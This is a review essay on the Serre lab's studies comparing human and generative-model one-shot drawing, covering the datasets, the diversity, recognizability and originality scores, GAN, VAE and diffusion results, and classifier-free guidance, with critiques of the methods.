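# One-Shot Drawing by Humans and Generative Models: The Studies of Victor Boutin, Thomas Serre and Colleagues

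## The one-shot drawing task and where the human drawings come from

One-shot drawing is the task of producing new examples of a visual category after seeing only one. Psychologists use it to study how people form concepts, and computer scientists use it to compare people with generative models, which learn from a collection of images and produce new ones. Between 2022 and 2024, Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University published three papers on whether a model given one drawing of an unfamiliar category can produce new drawings as varied and recognizable as people's. The first author of all three is Victor Boutin, whom the Serre Lab's *Lab Members* page lists as a postdoctoral researcher at ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse. The first two papers were *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) and *Diffusion Models as Artists* (Boutin,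 Fel and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper reported that a gap remained between people and the best models, and the 2024 paper described that gap as almost closed.

The 2023 paper defines the task in terms of probability. Let y be the exemplar, the single drawing shown to a person or model, and let x be any other image of the same size. The learner has to estimate p(x|y), the distribution of images in the category that y represents, and then draw samples from it, called variations. A model first learns from exemplars and variations in many categories, and then receives exemplars from categories that were absent from its training. An image of 48 by 48 pixels is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the learner has to estimate a distribution over that space from a single point.

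One exemplar is not enough to identify a category, because infinitely many sets contain any given object and any of them could be the true category, as Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) point out in *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*. A drawing of a cup with its handle on the right belongs to the set of cups, the set of cups with right-hand handles, and the set of round things with a loop attached. A second cup with its handle on the left would rule out the set of cups with right-hand handles. A learner that has seen only the first cup has to make assumptions about which features vary within a category and which stay fixed. Cognitive scientists call such assumptions inductive biases.

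### What people do with one exemplar

Most experiments on category learning ask people to choose among objects the experimenter has made. Participants can often succeed by picking the one that looks most similar, without any idea of how the category might vary. Tiedemann and colleagues asked people to draw instead. The researchers made eight shapes by hand, each with a main body and up to five attached parts, and kept them unlike real objects to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Seventeen people saw one shape at a time on a tablet and were asked to draw an object "that is not a copy of the Exemplar" but belongs to the same category. Each person drew 12 variations of each shape, for a total of 1,632 drawings.

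Participants could have copied the shape with a small change or drawn anything at all, so the experimenters tested for both. To test for copying, they had 15 other people reproduce each shape as accurately as they could. Another 15 people then saw a copy next to a variation and correctly identified the copy in 95% of trials. To test for arbitrary drawing, 15 people sorted 320 of the variations among the eight exemplars. They matched 86% to the right exemplar, where guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy was 79% for the drawings least similar to their exemplars and 87% to 89% for the rest. Evidently, people could make drawings that differed greatly from the exemplar but that others could still match to its category.

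The 86% figure is probably somewhat inflated. The experimenters designed the eight shapes to be diverse, which makes sorting easier. At each level of similarity to the exemplar, they also chose the test drawing whose similarity the raters agreed on most. Still, the margin over chance is far too large for these choices to explain.

In the same study, Tiedemann and colleagues also examined which features define a category. People drew straight-edged variations of straight-edged shapes and curved variations of curved ones, with a correlation of 0.99. Ten people marked the most distinctive parts of the shapes and largely agreed with one another. The experimenters then replaced the most distinctive part of a variation with the most distinctive part of another category's exemplar. For comparison, they also swapped indistinctive parts of equal outline length. When 15 new people sorted the 560 altered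 drawings, they chose the original category 69% of the time after an indistinctive swap, but only 32% after a distinctive one. Changing a short stretch of outline can therefore change how people classify a drawing. Tiedemann and colleagues caution that they gave the shapes features such as a spike and a twirl on purpose, and that natural objects may have fewer such features.

In 2022 Boutin and colleagues took their two scores, diversity and recognizability, from this kind of psychophysics. Diversity measures how widely one category's variations spread, and recognizability measures how often a classifier assigns them to the right category.

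### What the people in each dataset were told

Training a generative model takes far more than 1,632 drawings, so the Serre group used two large existing collections. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) introduced the first, Omniglot, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. It contains handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. The second comes from Quick, Draw!, an online game described in Google Research's *Introducing the Kaggle “Quick, Draw!” Doodle Recognition Challenge*. Boutin and colleagues built the QuickDraw-FS dataset from the game's drawings. The people who made the drawings in these two collections were not doing the same task as the models.

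| Source of the drawings | What people saw | What people had to do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiedemann and colleagues | One invented shape | Invent a new member of its category | 8 shapes, 204 variations each |
| Omniglot | A printed character | Copy it as accurately as possible | 1,623 characters, 20 drawings each |
| Quick, Draw!, source of QuickDraw-FS | A word, no exemplar | Draw the named thing within 20 seconds | QuickDraw-FS: 665 concepts, 500 variations each |

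The 2022 paper treated the drawings in Omniglot as the "human model" because people had made them. But those people were copying printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, so handwriting and pointer control account for much of the variation among the 20 drawings of a character. The Serre group raised this problem itself in 2023. Boutin and colleagues measured the spread within each category in a network's feature space and found that it averaged 0.37 for Omniglot and 0.48 for QuickDraw-FS, with maximums of 0.66 and 1.10. They attributed the difference to the instruction to copy. That is plausible, though the subject matter may account for part of it, since a letter can be drawn in fewer ways than a cat.

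Lake and colleagues did collect some drawings under the right instruction. For a separate experiment, they asked 18 people to "draw a new example" of 25 characters each, which produced 450 drawings, nine for each of 50 characters. The Serre group considers even Omniglot's 20 drawings per character too few for statistics within a category.

Quick, Draw! has the opposite weakness, because its players could draw freely but saw no exemplar. A player who reads the word "bicycle" relies on everything they know about bicycles. The game also favours drawings that a machine can identify, since a neural network guesses while the player draws, and the player earns a point if it guesses correctly in time. Google Research notes that some drawings are incomplete because of how the game works, even though their labels are correct.

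A word is also too loose a category for the one-shot task. "Clock" covers both dials and digital displays. To separate such cases, the Serre group split the drawings for each of the game's 345 words into clusters:

1. They trained a network of a type called SimCLR, which learns to give an image and altered versions of it similar features, on 15,000 drawings per word.
2. They passed another 5,000 drawings per word through the network and divided the resulting features into six clusters with a standard algorithm, K-means.
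3. They discarded clusters with fewer than 500 drawings, clusters whose members lay on average more than 1,800 units from the centre (a rule that seldom applied), and clusters whose centre lay less than 700 units from another.
4. In each remaining cluster they took the drawing nearest the centre as the exemplar.

They also removed two clusters of junk by eye. Of the 665 concepts that remained, 550 served for training and 115 for testing.

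These steps could well raise the human recognizability score. The clustering matches drawings to exemplars after the fact, by closeness in feature space. An eccentric human drawing of a telephone goes to a different cluster or drops out of the dataset, so it does not count as a miss. But when a model's drawing strays from the exemplar, it stays in the model's score. The classifier that measures recognizability is a separate network, but it was trained on concepts defined by the same procedure, so its categories follow the clusters too.

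Two things limit the bias. First, splitting one word into several concepts creates similar concepts, and a classifier can easily confuse drawings near the border between them, although the 700-unit rule keeps their centres apart. Second, the models also learned from the filtered drawings, so their training pushed them toward the same compact clusters. On balance, the procedure still seems more likely to help the human score than to hurt it. Boutin and colleagues concede that filtering should reduce diversity. Measuring its effect on recognizability would require comparing the filtered drawings with unfiltered ones or, better, with drawings by people who had seen the exemplars.

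### Models that learn from images and models that infer a program

The Serre group's models belong to three families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers and a compressed exemplar into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. It can then generate new images by combining new codes with information from the exemplar.

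A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Its training runs the other way. The procedure mixes random noise ε into a real drawing x₀ to obtain a degraded image

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, so that later steps contain more noise. The network receives x_t and the exemplar y and has to predict ε. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. To produce a drawing, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of its predicted noise at each step, with the exemplar as a constant input. The 2022 paper covered GANs and VAEs, and the 2023 paper added diffusion models.

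Boutin and colleagues call all of these statistical models, because they learn regularities from images without a built-in account of how drawings are made. They contrast them with structured models, which have one. The leading example is Bayesian Program Learning, which Lake and colleagues published together with Omniglot. It represents a character as a small program that specifies the strokes, the movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Given an image, the model thins the lines to a skeleton, generates many ways a pen could have traced it, and keeps the most probable. It learned the probabilities from images and recorded pen strokes of characters in 30 other alphabets. To make a variation, the model reruns the program with random changes to the shape, size and position of the strokes. Its inductive bias is explicit in that the strokes and their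 relations define the character, while their execution can vary.

Lake and colleagues tested the model by showing judges nine human drawings and nine machine drawings of the same character and asking which set came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 65% of the time when the experimenters removed the model's ability to build characters from several parts. In 2023 Boutin and colleagues objected that this kind of test does not measure whether a model's drawings are diverse enough. The objection is fair, although a judge who sees nine drawings side by side has some chance of noticing that they are all alike. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum restated the goal as a single model that performs five concept-learning tasks at a human level. The Serre group took up one of these tasks, producing new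 examples.

Handwriting is unusually easy to describe as a program of pen strokes, and the parts of a letter cannot move much before it becomes a different letter. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, studied looser categories using "alien figures" made of one to three angular pieces. Participants saw between one and six figures with a shared name and built another on screen. Of 135 participants, 42 only copied and 88 produced new figures. Asking for novelty made no detectable difference. New figures made up 63.6% of the output among people told to depart from the examples and 64.8% among the rest. Zhou and colleagues analysed only the 88 participants who produced new figures, and a human benchmark that included the copiers would look considerably less inventive.

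Their model shows how a program-based learner can deal with the underdetermined category. It treats each candidate category as a program h and scores it against the examples X by

P(h|X) ∝ P(h) · P(X|h).

The first factor favours short programs. If a program can produce all the examples, the second factor is 1/|h| raised to the number of examples, where |h| is the number of figures the program can produce. After one example, a category of 4 possible figures therefore has ten times the likelihood of a category of 40, and the broader category can be more probable overall only if its program is sufficiently simpler. Each further example multiplies the narrower category's advantage by ten.

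The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with people's judgments about which figures belonged to a category. It also predicted the figures people built much better than a model based on similarity alone did. But it missed some of their habits. After seeing a figure in three of its four possible orientations, people tended to supply the fourth, whereas the model gave all four the same probability. Zhou and colleagues then built a hybrid in which neural networks choose the parts and their connections within a drawing program. They trained it partly on the first model's output and partly on human figures, so that it could learn such habits.

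## Diversity and recognizability as two separate scores

Researchers usually evaluate a generative model with a single number, such as likelihood, the Inception Score or the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). In 2022 Boutin and colleagues rejected all three for one-shot drawing. Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to real images it has not trained on. The Inception Score uses an image classifier, Inception v3, and rises when the classifier confidently assigns the generated images to classes and those classes are varied. FID takes features from the same classifier, fits one Gaussian to the features of real images and another to those of generated images, and measures the distance between the two.

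Part of their case is that the Inception Score and FID need very many images and remain biased even at the customary 50,000, while Omniglot has 20 drawings per character. Retraining the classifier on so few drawings does not help. The group trained an ordinary classifier on 18 drawings of each character and tested it on the other two. Its test error began to rise while its training error was still falling, a clear sign of overfitting. A one-shot classifier with nearly the same architecture did not overfit.

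The test categories also differ from the training categories, and a classifier trained on photographs may not produce meaningful features for an unfamiliar character. Likelihood may also be a poor measure on new categories, because generative models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they trained on. GANs do not provide a likelihood, so it could not be used to compare them with VAEs.

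A single score also doesn't show why one model beats another. A model with a better FID may produce images that are more realistic, more varied or both. *CADMA* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, still describes this problem. The idea of scoring realism and variety separately predates 2022, and Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Sajjadi and colleagues. The Serre group added a pair of scores that can work with one exemplar and a few drawings per category. Most earlier diversity scores measure how much of the real data the generated images cover. The group's diversity score uses only the spread of the generated drawings. This makes it easier to compute but doesn't show how much spread is desirable, so the group looked to human drawings for a guide.

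### How the two scores work

To measure diversity, Boutin and colleagues pass a model's N variations of one exemplar through a SimCLR network, which turns each drawing v into a list of 256 features, f(v). Diversity is the standard deviation of those features:

σ = √[ (1 / (N − 1)) · Σᵢ (f(vᵢ) − m)² ],

where m is the average of the N feature lists and the squared term is a squared distance. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N is Bessel's correction, which offsets the tendency of small samples to understate spread.

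Suppose each drawing had only one feature. Four drawings with values of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 have an average of 5. Their squared distances from that average add up to 0.02, and dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a diversity of 0.08. Drawings with values of 3, 4, 6 and 7 have the same average, but their squared distances add up to 10 and their diversity is 1.83.

The choice of features determines what counts as variety. To train SimCLR, the group cropped, shifted, resized and slightly distorted drawings and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, so the features should change little under such alterations. A model that only tilts or moves the exemplar should therefore gain little diversity, which seems right for a test of invention.

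Recognizability is the accuracy of a one-shot classifier, a Prototypical Net. The network converts a drawing and one example from each of 20 categories into features, then assigns the drawing to the category whose example is nearest. It correctly classified 96.55% of human drawings of characters it had not trained on, compared with 5% for guessing, which gives a reference point for the models' scores. A poor drawing can pass if it is closer to its own category's example than to the other 19, so a character with a missing stroke may well count as recognizable.

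The two scores distinguish three kinds of behaviour. If the correct exemplar in the one-feature example is at 5 and two competing exemplars are at 0 and 10, the classifier assigns everything between 2.5 and 7.5 to the correct category.

| Behaviour | Positions of the four drawings | Diversity | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.08 | 4 of 4 |
| Good generalizer | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1.83 | 4 of 4 |
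| Scribbler | −3, 4, 8, 11 | 6.06 | 1 of 4 |

Both scores are needed because the copier and the good generalizer have similar recognizability, and the scribbler has the highest diversity. On a plot with diversity on the horizontal axis and recognizability on the vertical axis, the copier is at the top left, the scribbler at the bottom right and the good generalizer towards the top right. Boutin and colleagues describe ideal drawings as filling the whole region the classifier assigns to the category without crossing its boundary.

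### What the GANs and VAEs did on Omniglot

The group held out 150 characters, three from each of Omniglot's 50 alphabets, and tested two GANs and two VAEs on them. The basic version of each model had about 6 to 7 million parameters. The GANs produced recognizable drawings that closely resembled one another, while the VAEs' drawings were more varied but harder to recognize.

Boutin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the loss functions, the quantities that training minimizes. A GAN's generator can achieve a low loss by producing only a few common types of drawing, provided the discriminator classifies them as real. A VAE's loss includes every training drawing, even the unusual ones, so the model spreads its probability widely, and some of that probability falls on images that resemble nothing in the data. Both tendencies were already known from ordinary image generation, and the Omniglot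 results fit them. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of the loss function, because the GANs and VAEs also differed in architecture and in how they used the exemplar.

The settings of a single model also mattered a great deal. One of the VAEs, the Neural Statistician, trains on sets of drawings of the same character and learns to summarize what each set has in common. At test time it has to infer that summary from the exemplar alone. When the group raised the number of drawings per training set from 2 to 20, without changing the number of parameters, recognizability rose from 53% to 96%, about the accuracy the classifier had reached on human drawings. Diversity fell from 2.4 to 1.2. This is probably because a larger set makes it easier to learn which features define a character, which leaves less room for variation.

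The group compares this to a Bayesian learner, which overestimates how much a category varies when it has few examples of it. The analogy is loose, because every version of the Neural Statistician received exactly one exemplar of each test character. The versions differed in how much they had learned in training about how characters vary in general.

The other VAE, called VAE-STN, builds an image over a series of steps, attending to one part at a time. The group varied the number of steps from 20 to 90. Recognizability was highest and diversity lowest at 60 steps, but the number of steps had a much smaller effect than the training sets did.

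Both VAEs have a further setting, β. A VAE's training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the drawing x from its short code z. The second penalizes codes whose distribution departs from a simple reference distribution, so a higher β leaves less room in the code for details of the drawing. As β increased, diversity fell almost steadily, while recognizability rose to a peak and then declined. The main text of the 2022 paper puts the peak at β = 2.5 for VAE-STN and β = 3 for the Neural Statistician, although the supplement gives 3 for VAE-STN. Raising β past the peak lowered both scores, so diversity and recognizability do not always trade off against each other.

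To find the most humanlike model, the group placed the human drawings on the same plot, rescaled the two axes to make them comparable, and measured each model's distance from the human point. A Neural Statistician trained on sets of 20 drawings with a β of 2.5 came closest, and the group describes it as almost at the human level. The closest VAE-STN used 60 steps and a β of 2.25. By median distance across all settings, the Neural Statistician was again closest, followed by the two GANs and then VAE-STN.

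These distances are relative because the rescaling depends on how widely the tested models are spread. Adding a few extreme models would bring all the others closer to the human data point. The best set size, 20, was also the largest the group tried, and Omniglot has only 20 drawings per character.

The contrast between GANs and VAEs held when Boutin and colleagues used QuickDraw-FS in 2023, though the VAEs' drawings were less recognizable on this harder dataset. Recognizability fell from 86% on Omniglot to 78% on QuickDraw-FS for the Neural Statistician, and from 74% to 61% for VAE-STN. Diffusion models came closer to the human data point on both datasets.

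### How far to trust the scores

In the drawing experiment by Tiedemann and colleagues, people decided which category a drawing belonged to. Here critic networks replace those people, so the scores might depend on which networks are used. To check this, Boutin and colleagues measured the diversity of the human drawings of all 150 test characters twice, once with SimCLR features and once with features from a Prototypical Net. The two sets of values correlated at 0.86. Changing the strength of the image alterations in SimCLR's training gave rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 with the original values. With SimCLR features, replacing the standard deviation with another measure of spread gave a correlation of 0.63.

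The evidence for recognizability is weaker. The group compared the Prototypical Net with MAML, a method that trains a classifier to adapt quickly to new categories. The two classifiers' rankings of the characters by accuracy had a correlation of about 0.6, as did their raw outputs. This means that one classifier's results account for less than 40% of the variation in the other's, though the group takes the correlation as proof of robustness. The networks in each comparison also had nearly the same architecture, so they may well have the same weaknesses.

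Agreement between networks does not show that their scores match human judgment. The 2022 paper's evidence for such a match is a visual check, in which characters with low diversity scores consist of a few simple strokes and those with high scores are more complex. This is reassuring, but no panel of people rated the drawings. In 2023 the group acknowledged that the critic networks might not match human perception. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this again in *Latent Representation Matters*, but argued that the comparison is still fair because the same networks score drawings by both people and models.

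This reply answers only part of the objection. Using the same critics holds human and model drawings to the same standard, but the critics could still make different errors on each. A model might leave faint smudges or slightly broken lines that considerably shift a network's features but that a person would ignore. It might also make a drawing that the network classifies correctly but people can't read. People would have to judge both sets of drawings to establish how often this happens.

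Work on other kinds of images gives some reason to doubt these scores. Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics*, found that none of the common metrics they tested correlated strongly with human evaluations of generated images. Räisä and colleagues ran six pairs of realism and diversity metrics through simple tests with known answers, and every metric failed many of them. They concluded that no current metric can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms.

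Räisä and colleagues did not test the Serre group's scores, and some of their criticisms do not apply to those scores. Many of the metrics they examined were still sensitive to dataset size at around 10,000 data points, whereas a standard deviation is fairly stable with far fewer. The human data point also gives the group a reference that most metrics lack. But Räisä and colleagues found that a metric can miss a large difference in one feature when many other features do not differ. Diversity is also a distance over many features, so it could miss a small but important change to a drawing.

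The diversity score also does not measure how many different drawings a model makes. In the one-feature example, a model that drew only two pictures, at 3.4 and 6.6, and drew each twice would have a diversity of 1.85, slightly more than the good generalizer achieved with four different drawings.

Human ratings are a practical alternative, at least for a sample of drawings. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which AI models complete unfinished shapes, crowd workers separately rated each drawing's creativity and recognizability from 1 to 5. *SEVA* (2023), a benchmark of about 90,000 sketches by people and machines, includes data on how well people recognized both kinds. Such data would still be needed if a large AI model judged the drawings. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that an AI model tended to rate a drawing lower, relative to the human rating, the more its written reasoning focused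 on originality.

Averaging is another weakness. Each model's point on the plot is a mean over all 150 characters, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If people's drawings had a diversity of 1 for one character and 3 for another, a model with the values reversed would match the human average exactly while being wrong on both. Something like this seems to have happened, because when Boutin and colleagues looked at individual characters, the best VAE-STN came closest to people on simple ones and the best Neural Statistician on complex ones. They judged complexity by eye, from the eight characters on which each model did best, so the pattern is only suggestive, but models near the human average clearly did not draw every character as people do.

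The papers are also somewhat ambiguous about what a model should aim for. The 2022 and 2023 papers describe the ideal as high diversity combined with high recognizability, which would put the best model at the far top right of the plot. Yet the 2022 paper picks the model closest to the human data point as the best, and in 2024 Boutin and colleagues wrote that readers should interpret the plots by distance from that point. These goals can conflict, because a model whose drawings were more varied than people's and just as recognizable would be better than a model that matched people by the first standard, but worse by the second. Matching people is the sensible goal for a study of human cognition, but it makes the result depend heavily on what the people were doing.

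The people who drew the Omniglot characters were copying them, which Boutin and colleagues concede understates human creativity. They suggest collecting new drawings from people told to be as creative as possible. The Neural Statistician that came closest to people had the largest training sets, the setting that reduced diversity most. More inventive human drawings would have raised the human diversity score, perhaps enough for a different model to come closest.

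## Originality, and the features that make a drawing recognizable

Diversity gives a whole category one number, so it cannot show whether a model's most inventive drawings are also the ones the classifier gets wrong. In 2023 Boutin and colleagues therefore added originality, which scores one drawing at a time. A drawing's originality is the distance between its features and those of the exemplar:

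originality(v) = ‖f(v) − f(e)‖,

where v is the drawing, e is the exemplar and f gives an image's features in a SimCLR network.

Diversity measures how far drawings lie from their own average, regardless of the exemplar. In the earlier one-feature example, with the exemplar at 5, if a model makes four identical drawings at 7, their diversity is 0, but each has an originality of 2. One sentence in the 2023 paper swaps the descriptions of diversity and originality, but the formulas are clear.

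For any set of drawings, the average squared distance from the exemplar equals the average squared distance from the set's centre plus the squared distance between the centre and the exemplar. Drawings can therefore be original because they vary widely or because they all differ from the exemplar in the same way. Each QuickDraw-FS exemplar lies near the centre of its category, so human drawings should be about as far from the exemplar as from their centre. But across categories, each extra unit of distance from the exemplar came with only about 0.67 units of distance from the centre for people, and 0.43 to 0.61 for three diffusion models. Some of the measured originality thus seems to be a shared offset from the exemplar, especially in the models' drawings.

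The group also checked whether originality depends on how they measured it. With SimCLR features, a distance based on the angle between two feature lists ranked drawings much as the original distance did (a rank correlation of 0.85). The ranking from a Prototypical Net's features was less similar (0.62), so which drawings count as original depends a good deal on the network. The group again gives visual evidence that the ranking matches human judgment, by displaying drawings sorted by originality. Tiedemann and colleagues had instead asked 12 people to rate how similar each variation was to its exemplar.

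### Three diffusion models and the guidance scale

The three diffusion models in the 2023 study differ mainly in how they use the exemplar. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) receives it at every step as a second image, stacked on the noisy one. The few-shot diffusion model (FSDM) condenses it into a short list of numbers, which rescale and shift the features inside the denoising network. The classifier-free guided diffusion model (CFGDM) has the same architecture as the DDPM, but during its training the group replaced the exemplar with a black image 10% of the time. The same network therefore learns to predict both drawings that belong with the exemplar and drawings in general.

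Guidance combines the two predictions. At each step, the network's estimate of the noise also gives a direction in which to change the image to make it more probable. Researchers call this direction the score. If s(x_t|y) is the conditional score, computed with the exemplar y, and s(x_t) is the unconditional score, computed without it, the guided score is

s_γ = (1 + γ) · s(x_t|y) − γ · s(x_t),

where γ is the guidance scale. This is the same as s(x_t|y) + γ · [s(x_t|y) − s(x_t)], so guidance adds a multiple of the difference that the exemplar makes.

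If the conditional score at one pixel is 0.6 and the unconditional score is 0.2, the guided score is 0.6 at guidance 0, 1.0 at guidance 1 and 1.4 at guidance 2. If both scores are 0.2, the guided score is 0.2 at every guidance scale. Guidance therefore exaggerates features specific to the exemplar without changing those that all drawings share, such as the background colour. At guidance 0, the CFGDM is equivalent to the DDPM. The group used guidance 1 by default.

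The equation comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). An earlier method steered the model with a separate image classifier, and Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that it did well on classifier-based evaluations simply by fooling classifiers. That would be a serious problem here, because recognizability is measured by a classifier's accuracy. The CFGDM reduces this concern because it draws without a classifier.

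Boutin and colleagues plotted the diversity and recognizability of 1,320 models on Omniglot and 1,212 on QuickDraw-FS. These totals count some networks several times; for instance, the 320 CFGDMs on Omniglot were 64 trained networks, each run at five guidance scales. The diffusion models' drawings were more recognizable than those of GANs and VAEs of similar size, and their diversity was between that of the GANs and that of the VAEs. The diffusion models were closest to the human data point on both datasets, although the Omniglot point represents people who were copying.

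The group suggests that diffusion models do well because their task is easier. Each step only has to connect two levels of noise, while a GAN or VAE has to turn pure noise into a drawing. They did not test this explanation. VAE-STN also builds its images in many steps, but its drawings were less recognizable than the Neural Statistician's, so working in steps is evidently not enough to make drawings more recognizable.

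### Where people keep their lead

A model near the human data point may still do poorly on its more original drawings. To check for this, the group plotted generalization curves on QuickDraw-FS. For people and for each model, they sorted 500 drawings per category by originality and divided them into 10 bins of 50. They then averaged originality and recognizability in each bin across categories and fitted a smooth curve through the ten points. Each point summarizes 5,750 drawings, 50 from each of the 115 test categories.

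The FSDM stayed closest to the exemplar. Nearly 100% of its drawings were recognizable at an originality of about 0.25, but the proportion fell sharply as originality rose. The DDPM covered the widest range of originality, from 0.40, where 97% of its drawings were recognizable, to 1.15, where 70% were. The CFGDM's curve was the most like the human one. Above an originality of 0.53, people's drawings were more recognizable than those of all three models. At 0.75, the classifier recognized 96% of human drawings, about 92% of the CFGDM's and 87% of the DDPM's. It therefore failed to recognize the CFGDM's drawings about twice as often as people's, and the DDPM's about three times as often.

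The group then varied the guidance scale from 0 to 2. Stronger guidance made the drawings more recognizable and less original. At a guidance scale of 2, the model's curve was close to the human curve only below an originality of about 0.6. Even when the group used the best guidance scale for each level of originality, recognizability dropped severely as the drawings became more original. They found no model that matched people at high originality.

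The numbers they give for guidance 2 fit this account poorly. Originality ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 and recognizability from 100% down to 97%, which implies that drawings with an originality of 0.75 were about 97% recognizable, one point above people's. Rounding could explain a difference this small. But if the numbers are roughly right, people have a clear advantage only above 0.75, where the curve for guidance 2 ends and weaker guidance gives less recognizable drawings.

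At the high end of the curve, people could also benefit most from the filtering of stray human drawings from QuickDraw-FS. Some loss of recognizability is normal there anyway. The people who sorted variations for Tiedemann and colleagues also made more mistakes on those least like their exemplars. A similar imbalance appears in *PainterBench*, where human raters placed the average AI drawing at the 83rd percentile of human drawings for creativity but only the 36th for recognizability.

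### Why stronger guidance costs originality

Research on guidance from outside the Serre group helps explain this trade-off. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) tests guidance on simple data consisting of two narrow clusters of numbers around −1 and 1. Strong guidance pushed the generated numbers away from 0, the boundary between the clusters. Images far from a boundary are easy to classify, so recognizability should rise. But drawings near the boundary, which stretch a category furthest, become rarer.

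Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, traced how variety is lost during denoising. They assumed that a category contains several kinds of image, such as cats seen from the front and cats seen from the side. Early on, when the image is mostly noise, guidance strengthens the pull towards the category's average, which lies closer to the common kinds. Later, each image settles into one kind. Guidance does not prevent it from settling into a rare one, but the early pull leaves few images in a position to do so. In the last steps, guidance draws images of the same kind closer together, so fine variation disappears too.

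Jin and colleagues also found that changing the guidance scale during denoising improved both quality and diversity compared with a fixed scale. The Serre group used a fixed scale for each curve, so the same networks may be able to do better than its best curve shows.

The variety does not vanish altogether. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed mathematically, for a simplified model, that guidance magnifies the features of each kind of image while concentrating the results around one central image. This is the image the model would produce if it started from zero noise. They then tested large image generators on prompts whose results split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, more of the results matched the central image's version, but some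 of the other version remained even at high guidance. (Their guidance scale starts from 1 where the Serre group's starts from 0.)

These studies explain why diversity falls, but originality falls too only if the drawings cluster near the exemplar. They probably do on QuickDraw-FS, because the models were trained on exemplars from the centres of their categories and so learned to treat an exemplar as typical. It is less clear how strong guidance would affect a model trained on unusual exemplars.

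In 2024 Boutin and colleagues described the trade-off between originality and recognizability as inherent, because more widely spread drawings are more likely to cross the classifier's boundary. But as originality increased, human drawings lost recognizability more slowly than the models' drawings did.

### Which parts of a drawing matter

To find out why, the group compared the parts of a drawing that matter to the CFGDM with the parts that matter to people. The model's feature importance maps use the same two scores as guidance. At each denoising step, the group divided each score by its overall length, so that only its pattern across the image counted, and took the absolute difference at every pixel. They then added up the differences over all steps:

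φ(x, y) = Σ_t | s(x_t|y) / ‖s(x_t|y)‖ − s(x_t) / ‖s(x_t)‖ |.

Suppose a two-pixel image has a conditional score of (3, 4) and an unconditional score of (0, 2). Dividing each score by its length, 5 and 2 respectively, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). These differ by 0.6 at the first pixel and 0.2 at the second, so the exemplar matters more at the first. The group averaged the maps of 10 drawings to get one map per category.

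The human maps came from an online game, ClickMe-QuickDraw. A participant saw a drawing with its correct label and painted over the parts that seemed most important for recognizing it. The painted parts appeared on a blank canvas and were shown to a neural network. The participant scored points if the network classified them correctly within five seconds, and the number of points depended on its speed. The game used 250 drawings from 25 categories, all generated by the CFGDM so that both kinds of map would cover the same images. The 102 participants, mostly undergraduates, produced 1,050 maps.

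People agreed moderately about which features made a drawing recognizable. After the group removed outliers, two people's maps of the same drawing had an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.05 for two maps chosen at random.

The human maps concentrated on a few spots, while the model's maps were more diffuse and gave some weight even to the background just outside the lines. On a cat's head, people picked out the ears, while the model's map highlighted the whole outline. The model's maps usually included the parts that people chose, but on the golf club, the model's map emphasized only the head, while people also marked the shaft.

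The two procedures would probably produce some of this contrast on their own. Players had five seconds and were rewarded for speed, so they had good reason to paint only the most informative spots and leave the rest blank. The formula gives every pixel a value, and because it adds absolute differences, small fluctuations in the background accumulate instead of cancelling out. The players were also choosing parts for a particular network and may have learned what it responded to. Boutin and colleagues compared the two sets of maps by eye and did not measure how concentrated each was. A fairer comparison would reveal pixels to the same network in order of their importance in the model's map and count how many it needed.

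### Do people fix a few features and vary the rest?

Boutin and colleagues conjecture from the maps and curves that people's drawings are both recognizable and original because people attend to a few diagnostic features, which leaves the others free to vary. Some premises of this conjecture have much better evidence than others.

One premise is that a few parts of a drawing largely determine its category. The part-swapping experiment by Tiedemann and colleagues supports this well, because it changed the parts directly, and people usually chose a different category when a distinctive part was swapped. The Serre group also cites this study as evidence that changing the other features has little to no effect on recognition. This claim is too strong, because swapping even indistinctive parts made people's sorting less accurate.

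People must also preserve the diagnostic parts when they draw, and there is some support for this too. In the same study, parts that people rated as distinctive in an exemplar tended to have distinctive counterparts in its variations, with a correlation of 0.63. But people preserved much more than a few features. On average, 71% of an exemplar's area corresponded to some part of a variation.

The argument also assumes that this habit produced the human generalization curve, but the evidence for that is weak. The players who made the QuickDraw-FS drawings never saw the exemplars, so they cannot have picked out an exemplar's diagnostic features and may have relied on prior knowledge instead. The group correctly argues that such knowledge is unnecessary, because people generalize well from meaningless shapes, but this does not show that the players didn't use it.

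The group also did not measure which parts of the human drawings varied. If the conjecture is right, the ears should vary less across human drawings of a cat's head than less diagnostic parts do. Researchers could test this with the existing 500 drawings per category.

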